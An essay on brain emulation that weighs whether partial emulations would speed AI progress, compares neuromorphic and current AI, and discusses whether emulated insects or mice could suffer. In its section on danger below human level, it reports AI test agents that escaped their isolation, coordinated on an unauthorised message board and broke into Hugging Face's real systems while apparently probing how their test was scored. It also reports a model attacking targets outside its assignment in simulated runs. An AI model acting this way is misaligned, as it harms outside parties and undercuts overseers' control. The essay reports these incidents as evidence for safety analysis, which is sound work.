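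A project would find it hard to keep everything secret until it had a complete emulation, because the work needs thousands of microscopes and many years, and staff who leave take their knowledge with them. Researchers would probably also learn how the brain works while trying to copy it. Most proposals for making emulation affordable replace biological detail with simpler rules, and finding those rules means learning what the detail does. Researchers could also use any method for copying a whole brain to copy a small piece of one.

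### Would AI developers use the results?

Some emulation researchers hope that their findings will be used outside emulation. Schons describes emulations as tools for studying the computational solutions that nature has found, so that people "might deploy them elsewhere". What Bostrom calls spillover is therefore partly an intended benefit.

The historical record suggests that neuroscience doesn't contribute much to AI now. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and the networks that first did well at recognising images borrowed from studies of vision. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from engineering, as did most of the improvements since. The 2026 memo uses this record to estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation:

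years saved = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (investment / yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The last row of the table applies the same formula to a larger budget, which the memo does not do.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |
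| With $10 billion instead | 18 days | 77 days | 1 year |

These numbers are rough, and a language model helped prepare them. The formula treats emulation research as average neuroscience, although a project that tried to reproduce learning would be more likely than most to find something AI developers could use. It also assumes that each additional $100 million has the same effect. Even so, the last row shows that the low estimate depends on the small budget. Schons's estimates for a mouse or human emulation start at about $1 billion, so a project large enough to succeed would also be large enough to noticeably affect AI.

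People who believe the argument aren't reassured by neuroscience's record of contributing little to AI. They say it has contributed little because neuroscientists still understand so little about how brains work, which a successful emulation project would change. The high estimate partly allows for this possibility. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years gives an expected saving of one year per decade, or 10%.

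The memo also has an estimate of the benefit. The same $100 million would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million, mostly in a scenario where governments halt AI development long enough for emulation to catch up. Combining the two central estimates gives a break-even point:

0.000003 / 0.0021 years = about 0.14 percentage points of risk per year

If getting advanced AI a year earlier raises the risk of catastrophe by more than that, the 0.8 days cancel out the benefit. Many people who worry about AI would estimate a larger increase. The memo's numbers are therefore compatible with emulation research doing net harm, though the harm would be very small at this budget.

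### Is neuromorphic AI worse than the alternative?

Bostrom objects that the builders of neuromorphic AI could succeed without understanding what they had built. He compares them to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. He would prefer developers to work from mathematical principles, ideally with proofs about how the system will behave. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* similarly says that neuromorphic AI would lack both the faithful copy of human values that an emulation has and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might offer.

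This comparison made more sense in 2014 than it does now. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that learn from data, and their developers can explain only part of what happens inside them. They are much closer to the path Bostrom called "brute force", which he disliked for the same reason as neuromorphic AI. Nobody has built the well-understood alternative, so its builders' lack of understanding no longer sets neuromorphic AI apart. Neuromorphic AI could still be worse than current systems, for instance if it kept learning after release and drifted away from the behaviour its developers had tested.

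It is also uncertain how trustworthy a finished emulation would be. According to the memo, antidepressants, sedatives and even a change to one building block of one enzyme can alter how people think, feel or remember. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore resemble the original person on some long-term drug. The problem would be worse if modellers filled gaps in their data with machine learning, because training that rewards useful output finds something that works, which may not be what the person's brain does. In Lueckmann and colleagues' work on simulated fish, the most accurate program relied on connections that didn't exist. Training could similarly make a human emulation more capable without making it a closer match to a human brain.

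If that happened, the partial results would be more dangerous and the finished product less valuable, and both changes would weaken the case for the project.

### Does it matter what researchers finish first?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) address a different question: how to make the arrival of working emulations less dangerous. They conclude that it is probably safer for emulation to come sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

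Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, provided that people can keep their computers secure. If processing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising, and openness might add to the instability. Someone who accepts the argument about partial success would object to openness even if computers were perfectly secure, since AI developers could read every intermediate result. That person would also have reason not to start work on emulation at all, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning favours hurrying.

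They agree more about scanning. Images of a brain probably help AI developers less than accurate models of neurons do, so a project that scanned first and modelled last would leak less that they could use. But it would also give people less warning before emulations arrive. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that Bostrom also thinks the order of these steps affects how much warning people get.

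### Part of a brain, or a whole brain in low detail

The argument applies differently to the two kinds of partial emulation. It is strongest for part-brain emulations, which could be worth copying even if they did nothing interesting alone. Suppose researchers built an accurate model of a small piece of mouse cortex, including how its synapses change. If the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, as some neuroscientists believe, AI developers could copy the piece thousands of times and train the resulting network on whatever they liked. The worry is that this much larger network would learn the way a mouse does but have none of a mouse's other limits. However, nobody has such a model, and it might not learn anything useful outside a brain.

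The existing part-brain models are far from this. The model of the fly's visual motion system has no plasticity, and its modellers had to specify what it should compute. The simulated lobster ganglion would teach AI developers something about how neurons generate rhythms.

A low-detail whole-brain model includes all the regions but usually leaves out the slow changes that make learning possible. A human brain model of this kind, with fixed synapses, might hold a conversation for half a minute, though the Fudan model of a human brain can't hold one at all. Language models already converse for longer and at much lower cost, so AI developers would gain little from such a model. It might still be dangerous to people who relied on its judgement, because it could seem normal at first and then go wrong.

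How dangerous a partial emulation is depends more on whether it can learn than on how many neurons it has. Adding long-term plasticity to a model of one region could matter more for AI than extending a model without plasticity from 90% to 100% of a brain. The requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" on the 2025 report's website don't include plasticity, so a team could reach that milestone without producing the learning ability that people worry about.

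### Brain research as an aid to AI safety

Some researchers think neuroscience could make AI safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) observe that people usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, and cooperate. They suggest several ways to give AI these qualities, including training AI systems on brain recordings, building detailed models of senses and bodies, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks.

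Many of these ideas are hard to use for safety alone. An AI system that copes better with unfamiliar situations makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but it is also more capable, which is why companies would want it. Methods for examining a network's inner workings are easier to defend, because understanding an existing system doesn't necessarily help anyone build a stronger one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a narrower case in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers and contains the innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Developers need something like the learning part to build powerful AI. They don't need to know why people feel hungry, lonely or sorry for one another, but that knowledge might help them give an AI decent motives.

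According to Byrnes, a whole-brain connectome would add little to what AI developers can already find out about the brain's learning part. The cortex is fairly uniform, so laboratories can study it in small samples, and they have published thousands of papers on it. The steering part contains perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories work out about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show how the groups connect, which would help researchers choose which to study first.

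Critics reply that a connectome of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that people have misjudged this trade-off before, when some work intended to make AI safer also made it more capable. Byrnes accepts that this has happened but thinks each proposal should be assessed separately. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess that the work was harmful.

A project could reduce the disagreement by first mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would be cheaper to map than the cortex because they are much smaller. This would test whether wiring helps to explain the drives before anyone paid to map the rest.

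### How much AI progress has weakened the worry

In 2014 it was reasonable to think that brain research might be one of the faster routes to advanced AI. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, contrast impressive recent progress in AI with modest progress on emulating human brains, and the gap has widened since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The estimate was about an hour for a leading model from February 2025 and at least 16 hours for one tested in March 2026, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

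AI developers achieved this without emulating anything, so one more source of ideas matters less than Bostrom had reason to expect. Emulations would also have trouble competing on cost. The memo estimates that running one human emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $40,000 at real-time speed and $8,000 at its maximum speed of about five times real time, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

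These prices are a good reason to doubt that companies would replace AI with emulated workers. They are a weaker reply to the argument about partial success, because someone can borrow a learning method from the brain without running an emulation. The memo's estimate of how little neuroscience contributes to AI is more relevant to that argument.

The worry would become stronger if AI progress slowed. If current methods stopped improving, a new learning method from neuroscience could restart progress. If governments agreed to limit the largest training runs, such a method could let a small group do with modest computers what the agreement was meant to prevent. Regulators can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can stop neuroscience findings from spreading. Emulation research is therefore more likely to affect AI progress during the period of restraint that many of its critics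 want than while AI companies are racing.

### Danger below human level

Both sides of this argument tend to treat human-level AI as the point where danger begins. Bostrom's 2014 article defines human-level AI as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. By that definition, a system could be better than nearly everyone at a few dangerous tasks and still not be human-level.

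An incident in July 2026 shows that this danger is real. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

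METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The attacks were simulated, so they are evidence of how the model might behave, not a record of damage. Ordinary users also can't switch off the safeguards, as the testers did.

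People disagree about how close these systems are to human level overall, but they clearly have gaps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The agents were dangerous because they were very good at a few things, worked in large numbers and could reach outside computers. The incidents are therefore evidence about systems with uneven ability, and almost no evidence about a system that, like an emulated insect, would be below human level at everything that matters for an attack.

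If AI agents can accidentally break into a well-known technology company during a test, it is harder to assume that owners could keep their emulations from being stolen. This bears on Eckersley and Sandberg's condition about computer security.

### Thresholds for particular abilities

AI developers have largely stopped basing their safety rules on a single human-level threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate levels for a few kinds of ability, including cybersecurity and biology. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical, roughly speaking, if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a new model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra*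 (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical.

The difference between the two approaches is easy to write down. Let aᵢ be a model's score on ability i, and Tᵢ the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. A developer that uses separate thresholds takes extra precautions when

aᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for at least one dangerous ability i

To count as human-level, a model must score well on most abilities, whether or not they are dangerous. A model that is excellent at hacking but poor at law, teaching and accounting therefore becomes dangerous years before it reaches human level. A chess program that beats every human player is neither dangerous nor human-level, because chess is harmless and is only one ability.

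Separate thresholds also have weaknesses. The developer usually chooses them, runs the tests and decides what to do about the result. Several abilities just below their thresholds might be dangerous in combination. The thresholds measure what a model can do, but the trouble at Hugging Face also depended on what the agents tended to do and what they could access. A less able model that often ignores its instructions could cause more harm than a stronger one that rarely does. The institute's percentages are useful here because they measure how often a model attacks without being asked.

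### What an emulated insect could do

A perfect fruit fly emulation would have none of the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks. It couldn't read, write code, design a virus or persuade anyone. Running it faster or making a million copies wouldn't change that. The 700 agents could divide up an attack because they could exchange messages about it. Even honeybees communicate only about things like where to find food.

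A fly is good at seeing movement, steering, landing and following smells, and it does all this with very little energy. Someone could use these abilities to guide a small drone, which would probably interest armed forces. The risk is real but limited, because ordinary software already flies drones, and the harm a drone did would depend mostly on what people attached to it and where they sent it.

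A developer might also train the fly's wiring to do something else, as Jin and colleagues did when they trained it to move a simulated body. The result would be a small neuromorphic AI, and it would make sense to judge it by its abilities after training rather than by the animal it came from. Those abilities would probably be modest, given the network's size. Even if every one of the fly's roughly 50 million synapses were adjustable, the network would have about 1/3,500 as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

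An insect emulation is more likely to add to the danger through the methods used to build it. If a team learned to predict from a scan how any neuron behaves and how its synapses change, others could try the same method on a piece of mouse cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the evidence so far comes from animals measured in millimetres, and that any conclusion about larger brains is speculative.

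## Whether an emulated insect could be harmed

People might be able to harm an emulated fly, but only if it were sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Kicking a stone does not wrong it, for example, because a stone feels nothing. Many philosophers think sentience is enough to give a being moral status, which means that what happens to it matters for its own sake.

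Whether living flies feel anything is a separate question from whether a computer model of a fly would. Someone could be sure that flies feel pain and equally sure that no software does. Leaving aside the remote possibility that a model feels something although flies don't,

P(the model is sentient) = P(flies are sentient) × P(the model is sentient, if flies are)

Someone who puts the first probability at 40% and the second at 5% gets a result of 2%. Nobody can measure either number, but the formula shows why good evidence about living flies can leave a lot of doubt about models of them.

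### Do living insects feel anything?

The best-known argument that insects have experiences compares their brains with those of vertebrates. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) argue that the vertebrate midbrain, a region deep below the cortex, supports the most basic kind of experience, and that insect brains do a similar job. Barron and Klein's *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* describes that job as simulating the state of the moving animal in space. Insects have no midbrain, but a structure called the central complex brings together information about the insect's body and surroundings.

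Klein and Barron's argument relies on the claim that human experience arises in the midbrain, as *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (Key, 2016) points out. Some theories link consciousness to the prefrontal cortex instead, which would rule out consciousness in insects and perhaps in many mammals. *Subjective experience and moral standing* (Lamey, 2016) notes that Klein and Barron argue for experience of any kind, and don't try to show that insects feel pleasure or pain. An insect that experienced colours but felt no pleasure or pain would not be sentient in the sense used here. *Are insects sentient?* (Tye, 2016) adds that Klein and Barron don't say which insects would have which feelings.

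Evidence from behaviour fills some of these gaps. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) reviews it at length. In a 2022 experiment, Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solution at heated pads. The bees tolerated more heat for a sweeter solution, so they seemed to weigh the reward against the risk of injury rather than just avoid heat by reflex. Several studies have also found judgement biases in bees and fruit flies. Researchers train an insect to expect a reward after one colour and a punishment after another, then show it a colour in between. Stressed insects are less likely to respond to the intermediate colour as if they expected a reward. Biologists often treat this bias as a sign of mood in mammals and birds.

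Also in 2022, Dhruv Grover and his colleagues showed that fruit flies can learn to connect something they see with an event that follows after a gap. In people, this kind of learning seems to be linked to conscious perception. A distraction during the gap disrupted the flies' learning, which suggests they were using attention and working memory. But nobody has shown that insects can time their response to match the event, as mammals do.

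Each of these findings could be explained without feelings. Some experiments suggest that people can hold an image in working memory without having consciously seen it, so working memory may not require consciousness. Nerve cells that detect damage don't prove that an animal feels pain, just as light-sensitive cells don't prove that it consciously sees. Insects also often fail to respond to injuries as a mammal would. Birch replies that an insect's body might deal with injuries locally while its brain still experienced frustration or reward. Because this is possible, the lack of a normal response to injury is weaker evidence against sentience than many people would expect. Paul and Mendl (2016), in *If insects have phenomenal consciousness, could they suffer?*, say that many researchers remain cautious and agnostic.

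Birch leaves the question open and asks when the evidence is strong enough to act on. He uses two categories. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to work out useful precautions. A system that falls short of this is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

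Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates because they all have a central complex. He classes insect larvae, whose central complex isn't fully developed, and nematode worms such as *C. elegans* only as investigation priorities. Most insect species have never been given any of these behavioural tests, so the case for including them depends almost entirely on anatomy. Birch calls the decision a delicate judgement and accepts that another panel of experts might reach a different one.

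### Organisation or living tissue

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant processes are computations, so the right program could have experiences on an ordinary computer. Functionalists care about internal causes as well as behaviour, so the difference between emulation and simulation matters to them morally. A short script that made a virtual fly groom and feed at the right moments would still have almost none of a fly's internal organisation.

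One argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would never change. Replacing any single neuron seems unlikely to end the person's consciousness, and it would be strange if consciousness faded while the person went on talking about it as before. So a silicon brain with the same organisation would probably be conscious too.

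The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He repeats the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion, since if consciousness depends on biological material, it would change as the material changed. He also doubts that anyone could make the silicon parts. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would need to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties its signalling to its metabolism.

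Seth favours biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Part of his case is that brains may partly or wholly lack scale separation, because evolution had no reason to keep their computations separate from their chemistry. Researchers can try to measure scale separation, and the results would also help emulation researchers decide how much detail a model needs. But the results might not settle the question of consciousness, because experience could depend on chemistry that makes no difference to behaviour.

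People who share Seth's view often point out that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Both are true, and the disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like rain or addition. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he admits in Nautilus that he may be wrong to think that simulating a brain doesn't create a conscious system.

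If biological naturalism is right, the fly model of Shiu and colleagues feels nothing, and a perfect emulation on the same computer wouldn't either. On that view, greater fidelity would matter morally only if it also made the machine itself more like a living thing.

If functionalism is right, the answer depends on which parts of a fly's organisation matter. Birch notes that Klein and Barron's argument requires a liberal version of functionalism, in which the general kind of computation matters rather than the details of the neurons. Anyone who accepts insect sentience for this reason can't easily dismiss a model because its neurons are crude. An integrate-and-fire model has already reproduced activity in the fly's internal compass, which is part of the central complex. But a sense of direction doesn't give a fly anything to care about. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues never gets hungry,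 can't learn and is inactive until someone stimulates it, so it has no needs to weigh against one another. A functionalist can therefore reasonably think that a finished emulation would have feelings even though this model has none.

### Two ways to be careful

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, thinks people can decide how to treat virtual animals without settling this debate. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he says their moral status is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. Gizmodo quotes him saying it may be "best to assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as its original. If an experiment would be too painful for a living mouse, it may also be too painful for an emulated one. Sandberg suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers and making sure they have a good quality of life.

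The principle is easy to apply once everyone agrees that a model is an emulation, but it doesn't specify what counts as one. IBM's 2009 simulation was on the scale of a cat's cortex, but its wiring didn't come from any cat, and treating it as a possible cat would have been absurd. The word "could" also covers both a one-in-a-million chance of suffering and an even chance, which call for very different amounts of care.

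Birch relies more on what the model does. He would treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it controlled a real or virtual body and produced the same behaviour that made the living animal a candidate. He accepts that sentience might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but he doesn't think people should take the risk of assuming that it does.

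Birch also sees a possible benefit, because emulations might replace living animals in experiments. But if the emulations were sentient and researchers could experiment on them without limit, total suffering might rise enormously. He fears that people would dismiss the risk because a virtual insect or mouse can't pass any test that depends on language, and that the emulations would become their creators' playthings.

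### Four models

Worm models are the easiest case. Birch says that even a full emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a sentience candidate, because on current evidence the worm isn't one. Under Sandberg's principle, the model could have whatever mental life a worm has, which may be none. A comment on *The conscious nematode* cites an argument by the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine that *C. elegans* meets many of the criteria people use for consciousness but plausibly isn't conscious. If she is right, a worm model that met the same criteria would mainly show that the criteria are too weak. Existing models are also far from full emulations. In 2014 OpenWorm put a version of the worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which stopped when something touched its nose. But Birch notes that a real worm steers toward a smell using calculations inside a single neuron, which a model that treats each neuron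 as a point would miss.

A low-detail fly model is harder to judge. The living fly is a sentience candidate, so Sandberg's principle suggests caution if the model counts as an emulation. Birch's test gives a clearer answer, because nobody has shown that the fly model of Shiu and colleagues has judgement biases or can learn across a gap in time, as real flies do. The model lacks plasticity, so it almost certainly can't learn in this way. A team could train a similar model to imitate these behaviours, but Birch says people should discount any sign of sentience that a designer may have built in because it counts as a sign. He would take the same signs much more seriously in virtual creatures that had evolved them without contact with real insects.

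Whether an emulation of part of a brain could be harmed may depend more on which part it covers than on how many neurons it has. The lobster's stomach ganglion produces a rhythm, and a retina passes on visual signals, but neither evaluates what is good or bad for the animal. Birch proposes treating an organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from human cells, as a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem that produces cycles of sleep and waking, or an artificial equivalent of one. By the same reasoning, a model of a mouse's brainstem might deserve more caution than a much larger model of its visual cortex. Mapping the brainstem for AI safety harms no virtual animal, but a running model of it might be able to suffer.

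A faulty mammal emulation is the most worrying of the four. In the fly model, one wrong assumption about glutamate stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding. A similar mistake in a mouse emulation could keep the circuits for pain or fear constantly active. Sandberg's principle correctly implies that the emulation could feel pain, but it gives no reason to expect pain that never stops, or experiences that no healthy mouse has. Gizmodo quotes a warning that such systems would feel their own defects and have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

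Birch's behavioural test could fail here too, because an emulation that did nothing but have seizures wouldn't behave like a mouse. His discussion of human patients offers a better guide. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an illness left her unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain what they were doing. When she could communicate again, she described pain and terror. Birch proposes that doctors should assume patients in this condition can suffer. If the same caution applied to emulations, an emulated mouse that failed the behavioural test because of a fault would still deserve protection.

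If an emulated insect malfunctioned, researchers might be able to pause it, save its exact state and look for the fault, which would stop any suffering without destroying the emulation. But someone would have to recognise the problem first. Even pausing would be a difficult decision with a damaged human emulation. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that people would have a duty to look after it, and that it isn't clear whether they could store it while they tried to make a better version.

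### Games that hurt virtual flies

Some people were uneasy when virtual flies began playing games in September 2026. Mineault describes a Reddit user who accused the programmers of torturing the fly and compared the project to Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people in simulations.

Eon's fly prompted a similar debate. *The Mousing Problem*, a preprint from March 2026, calls the fly a "qualitative threshold in the ethics of digital minds" and argues that digital suffering is becoming measurable. It describes Eon's system as a complete connectome driving a simulated body, which overstates how much the brain model controlled. In an online discussion called *Researchers simulate an entire fly brain on a laptop*, someone asked whether running millions of contented virtual flies could make the world better. One person who replied leaned towards giving the fly moral consideration,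 but became much less confident after reading Eon's description of its methods.

Mineault writes that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody is torturing them. His technical reasons are that most of the demonstrations lack a loop from sensation to movement, some rely heavily on trained software, and a connectome is an incomplete record of a brain.

These are strong reasons to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly, but they don't prove that the models feel nothing. Bainbridge could still suffer when she couldn't respond, so a missing link between sensation and movement doesn't settle the question by itself. Mineault's conclusion also depends on assuming either that experience requires more of a fly's organisation than these models contain, or that software can't have experiences at all. The first assumption is reasonable for these models, and many people would accept one or the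 other. Mineault is therefore probably right about the games, but his denial is more certain than the technical reasons justify.

The Doom fly shows how little a word like "hurt" can mean. Its programmer chose to represent harm by stimulating two dopamine neurons. The model has no injured body to protect, and the programmer could have called the same signal a reward without changing the program.

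Hurting a virtual fly might also be wrong because it could make people crueller to one another. Immanuel Kant made this argument about cruelty to animals, which he thought don't matter in themselves. Sandberg mentions Kant's view in a blog post, *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, and says he is unsure whether a being needs to have experiences to matter morally. However, Kant's argument would apply equally to characters in ordinary video games, which contain no connectome.

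### A fixed line or a sliding scale

Laboratories need to know whether a law applies to them. British law on animal experiments, for example, covers vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), so a researcher needs a licence to experiment on a mouse but not on a fly. A similar rule could cover emulations that reach a milestone, such as passing the draft test for a fly or including 90% of a brain's neurons.

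The 90% rule would be easy to check, but it could encourage laboratories to stop at 89%. Companies would have reason to misreport how complete their models are, either exaggerating to gain publicity or understating to avoid regulation. The rule would also treat two nearly identical models completely differently. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* says that most people want to give similar concern to things that differ only trivially. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise suggest that some digital minds might have claims to degrees of moral status. If sentience itself comes in degrees, no percentage of neurons will mark where it begins.

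Precautions that increased with fidelity would avoid a sudden jump, but fidelity is the wrong quantity to use on its own. An accurate model of a retina probably needs no protection, while an inaccurate model of a whole mouse might be in constant pain. The precautions should follow the evidence that a model could suffer, as in this illustrative scheme:

| Evidence about the model | Precaution |
| --- | --- |
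| A circuit that plays no part in judging what is good or bad for the animal | None |
| Most of an insect's brain, without learning or needs such as hunger | Publish how the model works and how many copies are running |
| Behaves like a living animal that is a sentience candidate | Independent review of experiments |
| A mammal model with long seizures or signs of distress | Pause it until reviewers have examined it |

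The number of copies matters because software is easy to copy. If p is the probability that a model is sentient and n is the number of copies running, the expected number of sentient copies is p × n. A crude model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of sentience and a million copies gives 100, while a better model with a 1% chance and 50 copies gives 0.5. Because the copies are identical, the first result means there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million feel something, not that about 100 of them probably do. Such calculations depend on a probability that nobody knows, and a large enough n can make almost any program seem important.

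A sliding scale still needs thresholds. Birch's proposals suggest a workable combination of a low threshold for licensing and precautions that depend on the risk. He would require any company to hold a licence if its work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. Licensed companies would have to follow a code of practice, which might require them to justify the work to an independent panel, say how many candidates they were creating and publish any signs of sentience immediately. The threshold concerns evidence and risk, so regulators could apply it without knowing exactly where sentience begins.

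The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks doing so. Birch thinks the ban deserves discussion, and that emulating a sentience candidate neuron by neuron would be one of the clearest examples of research it should cover. But the ban would also prevent emulations from replacing animals in laboratories, and he leans towards developing codes of practice while the research continues.

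Strict rules for virtual flies would look odd in a country that has none for living ones. Birch discusses a proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings, but points out that this could mean very little where the law already neglects animals. MacSurfer gives two reasons to worry about a software rat even though people freely kill real ones. One is compassion, and the other is that people will need the practice before they emulate a human.

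Birch also thinks rules should be made ahead of the technology, taking account of where it could plausibly go. This matters especially for insects, because a working emulation could soon follow the right cell models, and anyone with the software could then run thousands of copies within days.
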